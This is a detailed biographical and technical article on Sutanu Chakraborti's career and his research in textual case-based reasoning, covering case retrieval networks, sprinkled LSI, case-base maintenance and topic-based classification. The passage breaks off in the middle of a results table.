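# Sutanu Chakraborti: career and research in case-based reasoning

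## Education, industrial research and the post at IIT Madras

Sutanu Chakraborti is a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, in Chennai. He works on case-based reasoning (CBR), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by finding similar problems from the past and reusing their solutions. He came to the subject through an engineering degree and several years of industrial research in India, and completed a doctorate in Aberdeen in 2007. His homepage lists his interests as "computational models of language, memory and learning". He has also published papers on product recommendation, search in Bangla and sorting documents by topic.

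### How case-based reasoning works

People often reason from past cases. *Case-Based Reasoning*, an early survey of the field by Aamodt and Plaza (1994), gives the example of a doctor who examines a patient, remembers another with similar symptoms from two weeks before, and starts from that earlier diagnosis and treatment. A program that works this way can do without a complete theory of illness, but it needs a store of past cases and a way to determine which similarities matter (in this example, symptoms rather than hair colour). It also learns, because each solved problem is added to the store. Aamodt and Plaza argue that keeping a concrete experience is usually easier than generalising from it, though someone still has to work out which parts are relevant and how to index the experience so that the program can find it again.

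A helpdesk illustrates the whole process. Suppose a company records every complaint and what fixed it, and a customer writes that a printer puts out blank pages after a change of cartridge. The program looks for old complaints that resemble this one (retrieve) and proposes the fix from the closest, such as peeling a strip of tape off the new cartridge (reuse). If the customer has a different model with the tape somewhere else, a technician corrects the advice (revise). The corrected version is then added to the record as a new case (retain). Shiu and Pal (2004), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, call these steps the four REs.

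Researchers in the field use the term "knowledge containers" for the places where such a program stores knowledge. These include the cases themselves and the vocabulary, which is the set of words or features used to describe them. The similarity measure determines how close "blank pages" is to "empty sheets", and the adaptation rules specify how to alter an old solution to fit a new problem. Knowledge in one container can partly make up for a lack of it in another. A helpdesk program with a crude similarity measure needs many stored complaints, because one of them has to match the customer's wording almost exactly, whereas good adaptation rules allow a few cases to solve many different problems. Much of Chakraborti's research is about filling one container automatically, or about how a shortage in one affects the others.

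### Engineering, industry and the first research degree

Chakraborti studied applied electronics and instrumentation at the Regional Engineering College in Rourkela (now a National Institute of Technology) from 1994 to 1998. He later earned two degrees in computer science, an M.S. by research at IIT Madras (2002 to 2004) and a PhD at the Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen (2004 to 2007).

He also spent about seven years at the Tata Research Development and Design Centre (TRDDC), an industrial research centre in Pune, first as a scientist and later as project leader of a CBR research team. Chakraborti gives no dates for this job, but it cannot have fallen entirely between his first degree and his M.S., which are only four years apart. Either he kept the job during the M.S., which would bring the total to about six years, or he returned to it after Aberdeen, or both. Working during the M.S.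 is plausible because IIT Madras admits external scholars, and one of Chakraborti's own later M.S. students was employed at a computing centre in Kolkata. A return after Aberdeen is also possible, because nearly two and a half years passed between his thesis and his first recorded course at IIT Madras.

A CBR team in Indian industry would have been fairly unusual at the time. Aamodt and Plaza traced the field to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding, and to the first system Janet Kolodner built in his group at Yale. By 1994 they saw Germany as having the most researchers, and mentioned India only as an example of scattered activity in Asia.

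Deepak Khemani, of the computer science department at IIT Madras, supervised Chakraborti's M.S. thesis. The two published together from 2008 to 2018, jointly supervised several students and shared teaching.

### Finding a subscriber when the details are wrong

dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, has one paper by Chakraborti from before the doctoral research, and it is about an industrial system. Balaraman and Chakraborti (2004), in *Satisfying Varying Retrieval Requirements in Case Based Intelligent Directory Assistance*, took on telephone directory enquiries. A caller wants a subscriber's number, and the details the caller gives often fail to match the details on file. Chakraborti's own surname shows how easily this happens: a caller who has only heard it may well ask for Chakraborty or Chakravarti, at an address they half remember.

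An exact search then finds nothing. A tolerant search, which scores every record for its resemblance to the query, would probably find the right person, but a telephone company has so many records that this could keep the caller waiting too long. Queries also differ in how much tolerance they need. A search for someone with a rare surname and a vague address needs to be strict about the name and loose about the street, while a search for a common surname may need the reverse.

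Balaraman and Chakraborti treated the subscriber records as cases and indexed the whole case base several times, each time at a different level of dissimilarity. A search can therefore start with records that closely match the query and move on to weaker matches. Much of the tolerance for mismatches is built into the indexes in advance, so the system has less comparing to do during the call. They introduced "levels of lenience", a "degree of lenience" and "search templates" to adjust how loose the search is for each query.

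A production system based on these ideas went into service at a large telecommunications provider. The two, who built it, describe its performance as "excellent", but their abstract gives no figure. The deployment is better evidence, since a telephone company is unlikely to use a slow system for real enquiries.

In the CBR cycle, this is almost entirely retrieval, because the telephone number needs no adapting once the program has found the right subscriber. The underlying problem is that a query and a record can refer to the same thing in different words. Chakraborti met this problem again in a harder form in his doctoral work, which dealt with whole documents instead of names and addresses.

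### Aberdeen

Chakraborti spent three years at the Robert Gordon University, supervised by Nirmalie Wiratunga, Robert Lothian and Stuart Watt. The thesis, *Introspective Knowledge Acquisition for Case Retrieval Networks in Textual Case Base Reasoning* (2007), is about getting a program to work out from a collection of texts how words relate to each other and to the cases, so that people do not have to supply these relations by hand. Chakraborti published six conference and workshop papers between 2005 and 2007, all with Wiratunga and Lothian among the co-authors.

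Chakraborti continued to work with colleagues from Aberdeen. Wiratunga was still a co-author in 2011. Stewart Massie, whom Chakraborti thanks in the thesis for help with part of the work, co-wrote papers with him in 2008 and 2010 and was his co-editor in 2023.

### The post at IIT Madras

It is uncertain what year Chakraborti joined the faculty. The course record in IIT Madras' *CS6250* shows him teaching an elective in January 2010, so he had joined by then. He published papers with Khemani in 2008 and 2009, but these are weak evidence that he had already joined, because Khemani was his former supervisor and the 2008 papers also have Aberdeen co-authors.

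He is now a full professor and a member of the department's Artificial Intelligence and Databases Lab. His homepage, the department's profile (IIT Madras' *Sutanu Chakraborti Home Page*) and the staff list in IIT Madras' *Current Faculty Members* all list him as a professor. Vidwan, a database of Indian researchers, still lists him as an associate professor, but that entry appears to be outdated.

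By November 2025, dblp listed 70 conference and workshop papers and four journal articles by Chakraborti. Twenty-one of the 70 appeared in the main proceedings of the International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning (ICCBR), the field's annual meeting. All the papers have at least one co-author.

Chakraborti lists six open-ended questions behind the research, though he says he is not equally active on all of them. One is how a recommender system should work when both sides' understanding keeps changing. In a camera shop, for example, a conversation can change the customer's idea of what cameras can do and the assistant's idea of what the customer wants. Another is whether a program could model the interaction of memory and language in a newspaper reader who has seen only a headline about an assassination and already expects to learn who did it, where and why. A third, related to the word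 "introspective" in the thesis title, is whether a program that reasons over text could learn by examining its own failures and ask people for help with the hard cases.

### Teaching

Chakraborti offers four electives, of which Memory Based Reasoning in AI is the closest to his research. Aamodt and Plaza use "memory-based reasoning" for an approach related to CBR that treats the cases as one large memory and reasoning as a search through it, and is mainly concerned with how that memory is organised. The department introduced the course in October 2008, and Chakraborti taught it in seven of the eight years from 2010 to 2017. Several of the teaching assistants, including Ditty Mathew, Devi Ganesan and K. V. S. Dileep, were also research students who published with him.

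Computational Models of Cognition covers programs that model human thinking, and Natural Language Processing covers programs that handle human language. The fourth elective, Introduction to Machine Learning, covers programs that learn from data. Khemani, B. Ravindran and Ashish Tendulkar have shared some of the teaching on memory-based reasoning, language processing and machine learning. Ravindran, a machine learning specialist in the same department, and Chakraborti jointly supervised the M.S. student Debarun Kar, and the three wrote papers together in 2012 and 2013.

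His core courses are for undergraduates and are less closely related to his research. Principles of Communication covers signals and systems, probability, random processes and information theory, which fits his first degree in electronics. He has also taught first-year computing, mostly programming in C. More recently, he taught language processing in the spring terms of 2023 and 2024, the cognition course in late 2023, and Foundations of Computer Systems Design, with its laboratory, in the second half of 2024.

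### Students and later collaborators

The table lists Chakraborti's doctoral students and the subjects of their papers with him. Each student's status comes from Chakraborti's homepage, except for Dileep, who appears only on the department's profile.

| Doctoral student | Status | Subject of the joint papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepak Padmanabhan | Completed; external scholar from IBM's research laboratory in India, jointly with Khemani | Collections of written problems and their solutions |
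| Ditty Mathew | Completed | Which cases a case base should keep |
| Swapnil Hingmire | Completed; external scholar from TRDDC | Classifying documents with little labelled data |
| Devi Ganesan | Thesis submitted | Trade-offs between kinds of knowledge in CBR |
| Anbarasu Sekar | Ongoing | Learning what users prefer, for product recommendation |
| Adwait Parsodkar | Ongoing | Reliability of cases; circularity |
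| K. V. S. Dileep | On the profile as a current student, having joined in 2010 | Measuring how complex a case base is |

The homepage lists one more doctoral student, Ashika Naidu, an external scholar from a research centre in Bangalore whom Chakraborti supervises jointly with P. Sreenivasa Kumar. He and Kumar have written papers together on extracting connections between brain regions from neuroscience articles.

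The group's current membership is unclear. The department's profile lists eleven "current" advisees, but the homepage lists three of them, Abhijit Sahoo, Neha Dubey and Shashank Shrivastava, as completed M.S. students, and the homepage may well be out of date too. Parsodkar is the most likely to be a current member, or to have been one until recently. He joined in September 2020 and published with Chakraborti every year from 2022 to 2025. His research summary, *Circularity in Case-Based Reasoning*, is about quantities that depend on each other, so that a program has to work them out together.

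The M.S. students have worked on a wider range of topics. Saurabh Gupta, who won a prize for the best M.S. thesis, worked with Chakraborti on recommender systems that help users find out what they want. Bibekananda Kundu, the external student from Kolkata, co-wrote a 2012 paper on collecting grammatical errors in Bangla and, ten years later, one on Anwesha, a Bangla search tool he built with Chakraborti, Arup Das and others.

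Padmanabhan, who publishes as Deepak P, is Chakraborti's most important later collaborator. They first published together in 2011, and their early joint papers, several of them with Khemani, were about making stores of past problems smaller or easier to search. They stopped publishing together for some years after 2013. Padmanabhan has co-authored nine of the 13 papers that dblp lists for Chakraborti since 2021, and the more recent of these nine include the work on explanation, fairness and circularity.

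Chakraborti also served on the programme committee of the 2022 ICCBR Doctoral Consortium, whose 17 members gave feedback on the research plans of PhD candidates from around the world (Bach and Kapetanakis, 2022, *ICCBR Doctoral Consortium 2022*). Ten of that year's 16 applicants got in. He and Massie edited the proceedings of ICCBR 2023, held in Aberdeen, where he had finished his thesis 16 years earlier. He also co-wrote two papers in the volume, with Padmanabhan and with current or former students.

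## Doctoral work: finding relevant text cases when the words differ

In his doctoral thesis, Chakraborti worked with free text, where two people can describe the same fault without using any of the same words. He cites a 1987 study by Furnas and colleagues, who found that people choose the same keyword for the same concept only about 20% of the time.

Textual case-based reasoning (TCBR) is CBR applied to cases written as free text. A TCBR program can find relevant cases despite differences in wording if it has information about which words are related and which words matter to which cases. Supplying this information by hand is slow and has to be repeated for every new subject, so Chakraborti wanted the program to learn it from the collection of cases.

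### Case retrieval networks

The thesis builds on the case retrieval network (CRN), which Lenz and Burkhard introduced in 1996. A CRN has a node for each word and a node for each case. Similarity links join words to other words, with a strength between 0 and 1, and relevance links join words to cases. In the simplest version, relevance links join each word only to the cases that contain it, and all have strength 1.

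Chakraborti illustrates this with four cases, "Cat fighting dog", "Dog licking cat", "Animals biting glass" and "Dog breaking mirror". For the query "dog licking mirror", the program activates the three query words and passes activation along the similarity links to "animal", "cat", "bite" and "glass". All the active words then pass activation along their relevance links to the cases. The program adds up the activation each case receives and ranks the cases by their totals. "Animals biting glass" gets a score even though it shares no word with the query, because its words are similar to "dog", "licking" and "mirror".

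The results depend on the strengths of the links. A person can set these by hand for the nine words in this example, but a real collection has thousands of words and therefore millions of pairs.

### Latent semantic indexing and sprinkling

Chakraborti's first source of link strengths was latent semantic indexing (LSI), which Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990. LSI starts from a table with a row for each document and a column for each word. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to rewrite the table as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. It keeps only the strongest few, on the theory that the rest mostly reflect accidents of word choice.

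The table rebuilt from the strong patterns has fractions in place of ones and zeros. In one of Chakraborti's examples, a document containing "filtering" and "clustering" but not "indexing" gains a positive weight for "indexing" because the three words tend to go together. These weights can serve directly as relevance links. Comparing two words' columns in the rebuilt table gives the similarity link between them.

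However, LSI ignores any classes the documents belong to. Newsgroup posts about Macs and PCs both mention drives, so "drive" can dominate a pattern even though it is useless for telling the two apart. Sprinkling deals with this by adding a few artificial words to every training document before running LSI, using the same words for all documents in a class.

Suppose a collection has three posts. The first is about a Mac and a drive made by SyQuest, the second is about an Apple PowerBook, and the third is about a PC with a drive and a VLB slot (for expansion cards). The last four columns are the artificial words.

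| Post | drive | syquest | apple | powerbook | vlb | mac-1 | mac-2 | pc-1 | pc-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Mac) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (Mac) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (PC) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before sprinkling, the last column in the table is "vlb". If LSI keeps two patterns, one merges posts 1 and 3 because of "drive", and the other is post 2 alone. "Syquest" then has a weight of 0.5 in post 1, 0.5 in post 3 and 0 in post 2, although post 2 is a Mac post like post 1 and post 3 is a PC post. With the artificial words included, the weights are 0.5 in post 1, 0.22 in post 3 and 0.45 in post 2. The program then deletes the artificial columns, because a new post has no class label, and compares the new post with the rebuilt rows.

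Adding more artificial words pulls the classes further apart, but it also distorts the table. In the extreme, all the documents in a class become identical, and the program can no longer identify the one nearest to a query. Chakraborti used a total of 16 artificial words for each collection in the main experiments.

He tested the method on six collections. Four came from a standard set of newsgroup posts. SCIENCE and REC (recreation) each had four classes, while HARDWARE was divided into Mac and PC posts, and RELPOL into posts on religion and on Middle Eastern politics. The other two, USREMAIL and LINGSPAM, were for spam filtering. The program classified each test document by a vote among the three most similar training documents. On the two-class collections, Chakraborti also ran a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two classes and was one of the best text classifiers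 of the time. The table gives the percentage of documents classified correctly, averaged over 15 random splits.

| Collection | Plain word matching | LSI | Sprinkled LSI | SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REC | 62.79 | 79.32 | 86.99 | not run |
| SCIENCE | 54.89 | 72.55 | 80.60 | not run |
| HARDWARE | 59.51 | 66.30 | 80.42 | 78.82 |
| RELPOL | 70.51 | 91.17 | 93.89 | 91.86 |
| USREMAIL | 59.23 | 94.67 | 96.13 | 95.83 |
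| LINGSPAM | 85.09 | 97.37 | 98.34 | 95.63 |

Sprinkling helped most on HARDWARE, where the two classes share a lot of vocabulary. It beat the SVM by a statistically significant margin on every two-class collection except USREMAIL. The comparison with the SVM somewhat favors sprinkling, though, because Chakraborti reports LSI results with the number of patterns that scored best on the test documents, which nobody would know in advance. The gains over ordinary LSI are more reliable, since ordinary LSI had the same advantage.

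### Classes that are ordered or nested

Sprinkling treats all classes as equally different from each other, which is often wrong. A one-star review is more like a two-star review than a five-star one, and a newsgroup on motorcycles is closer to one on cars than to one on graphics software. A hand-written formula for the distance between classes might not match the vocabulary people use.

Adaptive sprinkling uses the classifier's mistakes instead. The program runs the classifier on the training data and counts how often the classifier confuses each pair of classes. It averages the error rates in the two directions, and the higher the average, the more artificial words it adds to separate that pair (up to eight for each class). Nobody has to specify how the classes are related. Chakraborti and his supervisors wrote the 2007 paper on this method with Mukras and Harper.

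The experiments used nine newsgroups from two families (computing and recreation), reviews that rated actors from 1 to 5, and news stories in three unrelated classes. Chakraborti tried adaptive sprinkling with the nearest-neighbour vote and also used it to prepare the data for an SVM. The figures are again percentages of texts classified correctly.

| Collection | Vote, plain | Vote, LSI | Vote, adaptive | SVM, plain | SVM, LSI | SVM, adaptive |
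| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested newsgroups | 48.02 | 49.53 | 60.40 | 65.47 | 65.71 | 66.33 |
| Ordered reviews | 25.84 | 29.08 | 31.00 | 30.12 | 31.12 | 32.08 |
| Unrelated news | 93.47 | 94.80 | 95.20 | 94.27 | 95.27 | 95.27 |

The largest gain was on the nested newsgroups, although the vote still trailed the plain SVM by five points. All the methods did badly on the reviews, where guessing would be 20% accurate. Chakraborti put this down partly to reviewers who give different ratings to the same opinion. His tables of mistakes show that the wrong ratings moved closer to the correct ones, which accuracy doesn't measure because it counts all wrong ratings equally.

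It is unclear how much of this comes from adapting to the mistakes and how much from simply having class terms. Chakraborti compared adaptive with ordinary sprinkling only on REC and SCIENCE, whose classes he treated as unrelated. The adaptive version was about half a percentage point better there.

### Words linked through other words

Related words do not always occur together. In 24 million words from the newspaper *Le Monde*, Lemaire and Denhière found "internet" 131 times and "web" 94 times, but never together. A program that only counts shared documents would treat them as unrelated. But if "web" occurs with "browse" in one document, and "internet" occurs with "browse" in another, the program can link "web" and "internet" through "browse". This is a second-order association, and a third-order association goes through two intermediate words.

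Chakraborti combined the three orders into one similarity score:

similarity(a, b) = α × first-order(a, b) + β × second-order(a, b) + γ × third-order(a, b)

The first-order strength is the number of documents that contain both words. The other two strengths are the numbers of different paths between the words. The program scales all three to lie between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ set their relative importance.

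Matrix multiplication is a quick way to count the paths. If a table has a 1 wherever two words share a document, its square gives the number of second-order paths. Mill and Kontostathis used the cube in 2004 to count third-order paths, but Chakraborti found that it also counts paths that double back, such as one from "web" to "page", back to "web" and on to "browse". In one four-word example, the cube gave five paths between two words, only one of which was genuine. For two words that share a document, his correction subtracts n + m − 1 from the count, where n and m are the numbers of direct neighbours each word has.

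The next table compares direct associations with all three orders, and then with all three orders plus sprinkling.

| Collection | First order only | Up to third order | Up to third order, sprinkled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REC | 82.71 | 85.30 | 85.74 |
| SCIENCE | 77.04 | 82.54 | 83.39 |
| HARDWARE | 71.71 | 74.51 | 80.44 |
| RELPOL | 93.09 | 95.30 | 93.93 |
| USREMAIL | 95.77 | 96.40 | 96.30 |
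| LINGSPAM | 98.26 | 98.59 | 98.38 |

The indirect links improved results on every collection and worked better than similarities taken from latent semantic indexing (LSI). Without class terms, the method still did worse than the support vector machine (SVM) on HARDWARE. Adding those terms, a technique called sprinkling, fixed this but made results on RELPOL slightly worse.

These figures again use the settings of α, β and γ that scored best. For the two-class collections, Chakraborti also used a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly recombines and mutates the best settings so far) to choose β and γ from the training data alone. With sprinkling, the method then scored 79.4% on HARDWARE, 93.0% on RELPOL, 95.9% on USREMAIL and 98.1% on LINGSPAM, compared with 78.8%, 92.3%, 95.8% and 96.4% for the SVM in this round. It still led on all four, but by less than one point on the first three.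 A better reason to prefer the method may be that an expert can look up why the program rates two words as similar, and change the link if it is wrong.

### The Fast Case Retrieval Network

Both LSI and indirect associations fill the network with links. Once almost every word has a link to every other, activation has to travel along all of them for each query, and retrieval becomes slow. The Fast Case Retrieval Network, which Chakraborti published in 2006 with Orecchioni and his supervisors, does this part of the work in advance. For each word w and case c, it computes a combined weight:

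combined(w, c) = sum over all words v of similarity(w, v) × relevance(v, c)

For example, suppose "mirror" has a similarity of 0.8 to "glass" and no link to "animal" or "bite". Its combined weight for "Animals biting glass" is then 0.8. When a query arrives, the program looks up the combined weights of the query words and adds them up for each case. The ranking is the same as before because the program does the same sum in a different order.

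An ordinary CRN goes through each query word, each word related to it, and each case linked to those words. The fast version skips the middle step and needs less working memory. With E words and C cases, an ordinary CRN holds about E + E² + C(E + 1) numbers, and the fast version drops the E² term. For 10,000 words and 1,000 cases, this reduces the total from about 110 million numbers to 10 million. The program still has to keep the similarities in storage to update the weights when the words or cases change.

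Chakraborti timed both versions on 1,000 artificial cases in which every word had a similarity link to every other, the worst case for the ordinary network. With 1,000 words, the ordinary network took 0.04 seconds per query and the fast one took under a thousandth of a second. With 10,000 words, the times were 4.98 and 0.02 seconds. When there were no similarity links, both took under a thousandth of a second even with 8,000 words. He also tested them on 2,189 personal emails in 76 folders, with similarities from LSI. At 6,000 words, the ordinary network took 2.82 seconds and the fast one took 0.01.

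The timings cover only retrieval, not the work done in advance. The speed-up shrinks when each word has relevance links to only a few cases, because the table of combined weights is then much fuller than the table it replaces.

### Picturing a case base and measuring its difficulty

Accuracy differed greatly between collections, and Chakraborti wanted to see why. With Beresi, Massie and his supervisors, he developed a way to draw the word-document table as an image, with a light dot wherever a document contains a word. The image shows very little when the documents and words are in arbitrary order, so the program reorders them. It keeps the first document in place, puts the most similar one next to it, and keeps adding the document most similar to those already placed, giving most weight to the latest. It then does the same with the words. Topics appear as light patches. USREMAIL separated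 clearly into its two classes, but HARDWARE hardly separated.

The Global Alignment Measure (GAME) turns this ordering into a number. In the version for classification, the program reads off the class labels in their new order and counts the changes from one class to another. Ten emails might come out as SSLSSLSLLL, where S is spam and L is legitimate. That sequence has five changes, and a perfectly separated one would have a single change. For n documents in k classes, the score is:

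GAME = log [(n − k) / (changes − (k − 1))]

The ten emails score log 2. The score is zero if two equally large classes alternate throughout, and it rises as the collection becomes easier.

Over the four two-class collections, the correlation between GAME and accuracy was 0.77 for plain word matching, 0.92 for LSI, 0.90 for the SVM, and between 0.88 and 0.94 for the other three classifiers Chakraborti tried. With only four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these was significant. REC also came out as easier than SCIENCE on GAME. Chakraborti writes that all the classifiers agreed, but in his table two of the five scored about ten points higher on SCIENCE. The measure was promising but needed testing on many more collections.

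### Limitations and later developments

In the final chapter, Chakraborti notes that the methods learn only from the collection and start from single words. He suggests adding phrases, and outside knowledge from sources such as WordNet (a database of word meanings) or Wikipedia. Updating the similarities when cases are added or removed also needed more work, and he had not tested the images on users.

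The most serious gap is that he tested accuracy only on classification, because he could not easily get collections in which people had judged which texts were relevant to a query. The results show that a document's nearest neighbours were more often in the right class, but they do not show whether a helpdesk would find more useful old complaints.

Programs now often do this kind of matching with learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts. The network is trained on so much other text that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. LSI was an early version of this, computed from a single collection. Training on general text supplies much of the outside knowledge that Chakraborti's methods lacked, so the network can relate "dog" to "animal" even if no document in the case base does. Large language models can also compare two texts directly.

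CBR researchers have since become interested in using retrieved cases to help language models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Yin and Leake, in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse* (2026), cite work by Wiratunga, Massie and others that uses past cases in this way for legal questions. Wiratunga also helped organise a 2025 workshop on combining CBR with language models. The preface to its proceedings, *Case-Based Reasoning and Large Language Model Synergies (CBR-LLM)*, suggests that CBR could help refine prompts, reduce the false statements that models make up, and give models a lasting memory of conversations.

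Yin and Leake tested a simple memory of this kind. Their program stores each question a model has answered, its answer, and whether the answer was right. For each new question, it uses embeddings to find the most similar old one and shows the model that record. They tried this with six older models on multiple-choice questions in history, science and mathematics. Accuracy rose in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and subject and fell in two, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. The largest gain was for phi-4 in mathematics, from 78.8% to 90.9%.

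## Research at IIT Madras on what a case base knows

Sprinkling, which Chakraborti developed in Aberdeen, requires someone to read every training document and give it a class label. At IIT Madras, he and Swapnil Hingmire adapted it to work with far less labelling. With other students, he studied which cases a program should keep, what makes a case base hard to use, and whether a case could store more than one problem and its solution.

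### Labelling topics instead of documents

Hingmire's method starts with a topic model, a program that finds themes in a collection of texts without any labels. The model he used, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), assumes that each document mixes several topics and that each topic favours certain words. The program first assigns every word in every document to a random topic. It then goes through the words many times and picks a new topic for each, with these odds:

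chance of topic t for word w in document d ∝ (share of t's words that are w) × (number of words in d assigned to t)

Small constants keep every topic's probability above zero. Words that often occur in the same documents gradually collect in the same topic. At the end, each topic has a list of typical words and each document has a mix of topics.

Hingmire and Chakraborti published a first version, ClassifyLDA, in 2013 with Sandeep Chougule and Girish Palshikar. A person reads each topic's typical words and gives the topic a class label. The program replaces the topics with these classes, runs the model again, and puts each new document in its most prominent class.

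In *Sprinkling Topics for Weakly Supervised Text Classification*, Hingmire and Chakraborti (2014) added artificial words to the texts being classified. In one example, the program had to separate newsgroup posts on medicine from posts on space. LDA found four topics. One had words like "doctor" and "disease", another had "nasa" and "orbit", and a third was about health research. The fourth had "science", "theory" and "idea", which fit either class, so it got both labels. After running the model again with classes in place of topics, the program estimated how much of each post belonged to each class and added artificial words in proportion. A post that was 70% medicine would get seven medicine words and three space words. A final run produced two topics, one clearly about medicine and the other clearly about space.

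The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of documents put in a class that belong there with the share of the class's documents that the program finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column gives the scores of a support vector machine (SVM) trained on labelled documents.

| Task | ClassifyLDA | With sprinkling | SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, space | 0.892 | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Politics, religion | 0.836 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
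| Politics, science | 0.887 | 0.901 | 0.910 |
| Computing, religion, science | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| Politics, recreation, religion, science | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.862 |
| Real or simulated cars or aircraft (four classes) | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.820 |
| Cars, aviation | 0.926 | 0.910 | 0.934 |
| Real, simulated | 0.918 | 0.902 | 0.923 |
| University web pages | 0.627 | 0.672 | 0.730 |

The saving in labour was very large. The three tasks on cars and aircraft used about 58,600 training articles, and the annotator had to read only 30 words for each of eight topics. But sprinkling did worse than ClassifyLDA on all three, and Hingmire and Chakraborti offer no explanation. On the other tasks, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from sprinkling, because ClassifyLDA also differed in allowing only one label per topic.

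The SVM was also a weaker baseline than it looks, because it used only each document's mix of topics, which loses a lot of detail. An SVM that used the words might have done better.

Hingmire and Chakraborti published a longer paper on topic labelling at the SIGIR conference the same year, and dblp lists a 2017 paper, *WikiLDA*, that used Wikipedia. *Topics and Label Propagation* (Pawar, Ramrakhiyani and colleagues, 2017) kept the labelled topics but linked similar documents in a graph so that labels could spread between them. Hingmire was a co-author, but Chakraborti was not. A language model can now often classify documents from a description of the classes alone.

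### Deciding which cases to keep

A program that stores every problem it solves ends up with many cases it doesn't need. Deleting some makes searches faster but can reduce the program's competence, the range of problems it can solve. In 1999, Barry Smyth and Elizabeth McKenna published a way to find a "footprint", a small set of cases that can solve every problem the full case base can.

Their method treats the stored cases as a sample of future problems. Each case gets credit for every other case it can solve, but less for those that many cases can solve. The program goes through the cases from most credit to least and keeps a case only if none of those already kept can solve it.

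This assumes that a program solves each problem from one old case. To cover programs that combine several cases, Ditty Mathew and Chakraborti replaced the credit with a "retention score" in *Competence Guided Casebase Maintenance for Compositional Adaptation Applications* (2016).

Suppose a case base holds the prices (in thousands) of four flats in one building, and an estimate within 10% counts as correct. To price another flat, the program can either copy the price of the flat nearest in size or continue the price trend from the two nearest.

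| Flat | Price | What can solve it | First score | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 room | 92 | The 2-room flat | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 2 rooms | 100 | The 1-room flat or the 3-room flat | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 108 | The 2-room flat | 1 | 1.65 |
| 5 rooms | 124 | The 2-room and 3-room flats together | 0 | 1 |

Copying the price of the 3-room flat would underprice the 5-room flat by 13%. Comparing the 2-room and 3-room flats shows that each extra room adds 8 to the price, which gives the right answer.

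A case's first score is a sum with one term for each case it helps to solve:

1 / [(1 + number of solutions that do without it) × (1 + number of other cases it needs)]

The 2-room flat gets 1 for the 1-room flat, 1 for the 3-room flat and 0.5 for the 5-room flat, where it needs help. The program then updates the scores repeatedly. In each round, the term for a case x becomes:

old score of x / (1 + total old score of the other cases needed to solve x)

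A case therefore scores highly if it helps to solve other high-scoring cases and needs little help doing so. The idea comes from PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it. The scores in Mathew and Chakraborti's own example run from exactly 1 to 2, and they fit this formula if the program rescales them to that range after every round. The final scores in the table are rescaled in the same way.

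Smyth and McKenna's method would keep only the 2-room flat, because it counts any case that helps with a solution as able to provide it alone. The 5-room flat would then have no solution. The new method also keeps the 2-room flat first and drops the 1-room and 3-room flats, which it can solve. When it gets to the 5-room flat, one of the two flats needed is gone, so it keeps the 5-room flat as well. (Keeping the 2-room and 3-room flats would have worked equally well.)

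Mathew and Chakraborti tested the method on artificial data, where they assumed that each case's nearest one, two or four neighbours could solve it together. The new footprint was bound to cover every case, since the method keeps any case that the ones already kept can't solve. The old footprint covered every case only when one neighbour was enough. As solutions needed more neighbours, the new footprint grew while the old one shrank.

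A short version, *Competence Guided Model for Casebase Maintenance* (2017), appeared in a track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) for the best papers from related conferences. Both versions apply the method to dictionaries, where a reader must know all the main words in a definition to understand the word it defines. The old footprint covered under 30% of the words in the dictionary networks. Mathew and Chakraborti suggest the scores could also put Wikipedia articles in a good order for learning, but their tests measured coverage and did not involve learners.

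The assumption that neighbours can solve a case leaves out how good the solution is. In a journal version, Mathew and Chakraborti (2017) added a weighted score that accounts for solution quality and tested it on housing data. In 2019, they replaced the step-by-step selection with a method that optimises footprint size and solution quality together.

### What makes a case base hard, and what can replace cases

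Some subjects need more cases than others. Chakraborti's earlier measure of difficulty, GAME, put similar documents next to each other and counted how often the class changed from one to the next. In 2014, he and K. V. S. Dileep tried a measure based on fractal dimension, which describes how jagged a shape is.

Dileep and Chakraborti used fractal dimension to estimate how rugged the border between two classes is. A rugged border makes it more likely that a document's nearest neighbours are on the wrong side. Fractal dimension measures how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover a shape grows as the boxes shrink. If the boxes are half as wide, a straight line takes twice as many, giving it a dimension of 1, and a filled square takes four times as many, giving it a dimension of 2. A coastline that takes 2.4 times as many has a dimension of log 2.4 / log 2, or about 1.26. Dileep and Chakraborti's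 measure had a strong negative correlation with the accuracy of several classifiers, and they also tried it on data other than text. Marasca, Casanova and Teixeira (2019) later proposed their own fractal measure in *Assessing classification complexity of datasets using fractals*.

Devi Ganesan and Chakraborti then studied how far other knowledge can make up for missing cases. CBR researchers had long known this was possible but had no common unit for comparing improvements such as a better similarity measure and a new adaptation rule. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Tradeoffs in Case-Based Reasoning* (Ganesan and Chakraborti, 2018) used the size of Smyth and McKenna's footprint as that unit. If a new rule cuts the footprint from 18 cases to 11, the rule is worth seven cases.

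They began with 27 artificial cases that followed the formula D = 6A + 3B + C, where A, B and C could each be 1, 2 or 3. The program had to predict D to within 10%. The table shows the average footprint for different similarity weights and adaptation rules. The partial rule adjusts for differences in A, B and C by the wrong amounts, and the exact rule uses the true formula.

| Weights for A, B, C | No adaptation | Partial rule | Exact rule |
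| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
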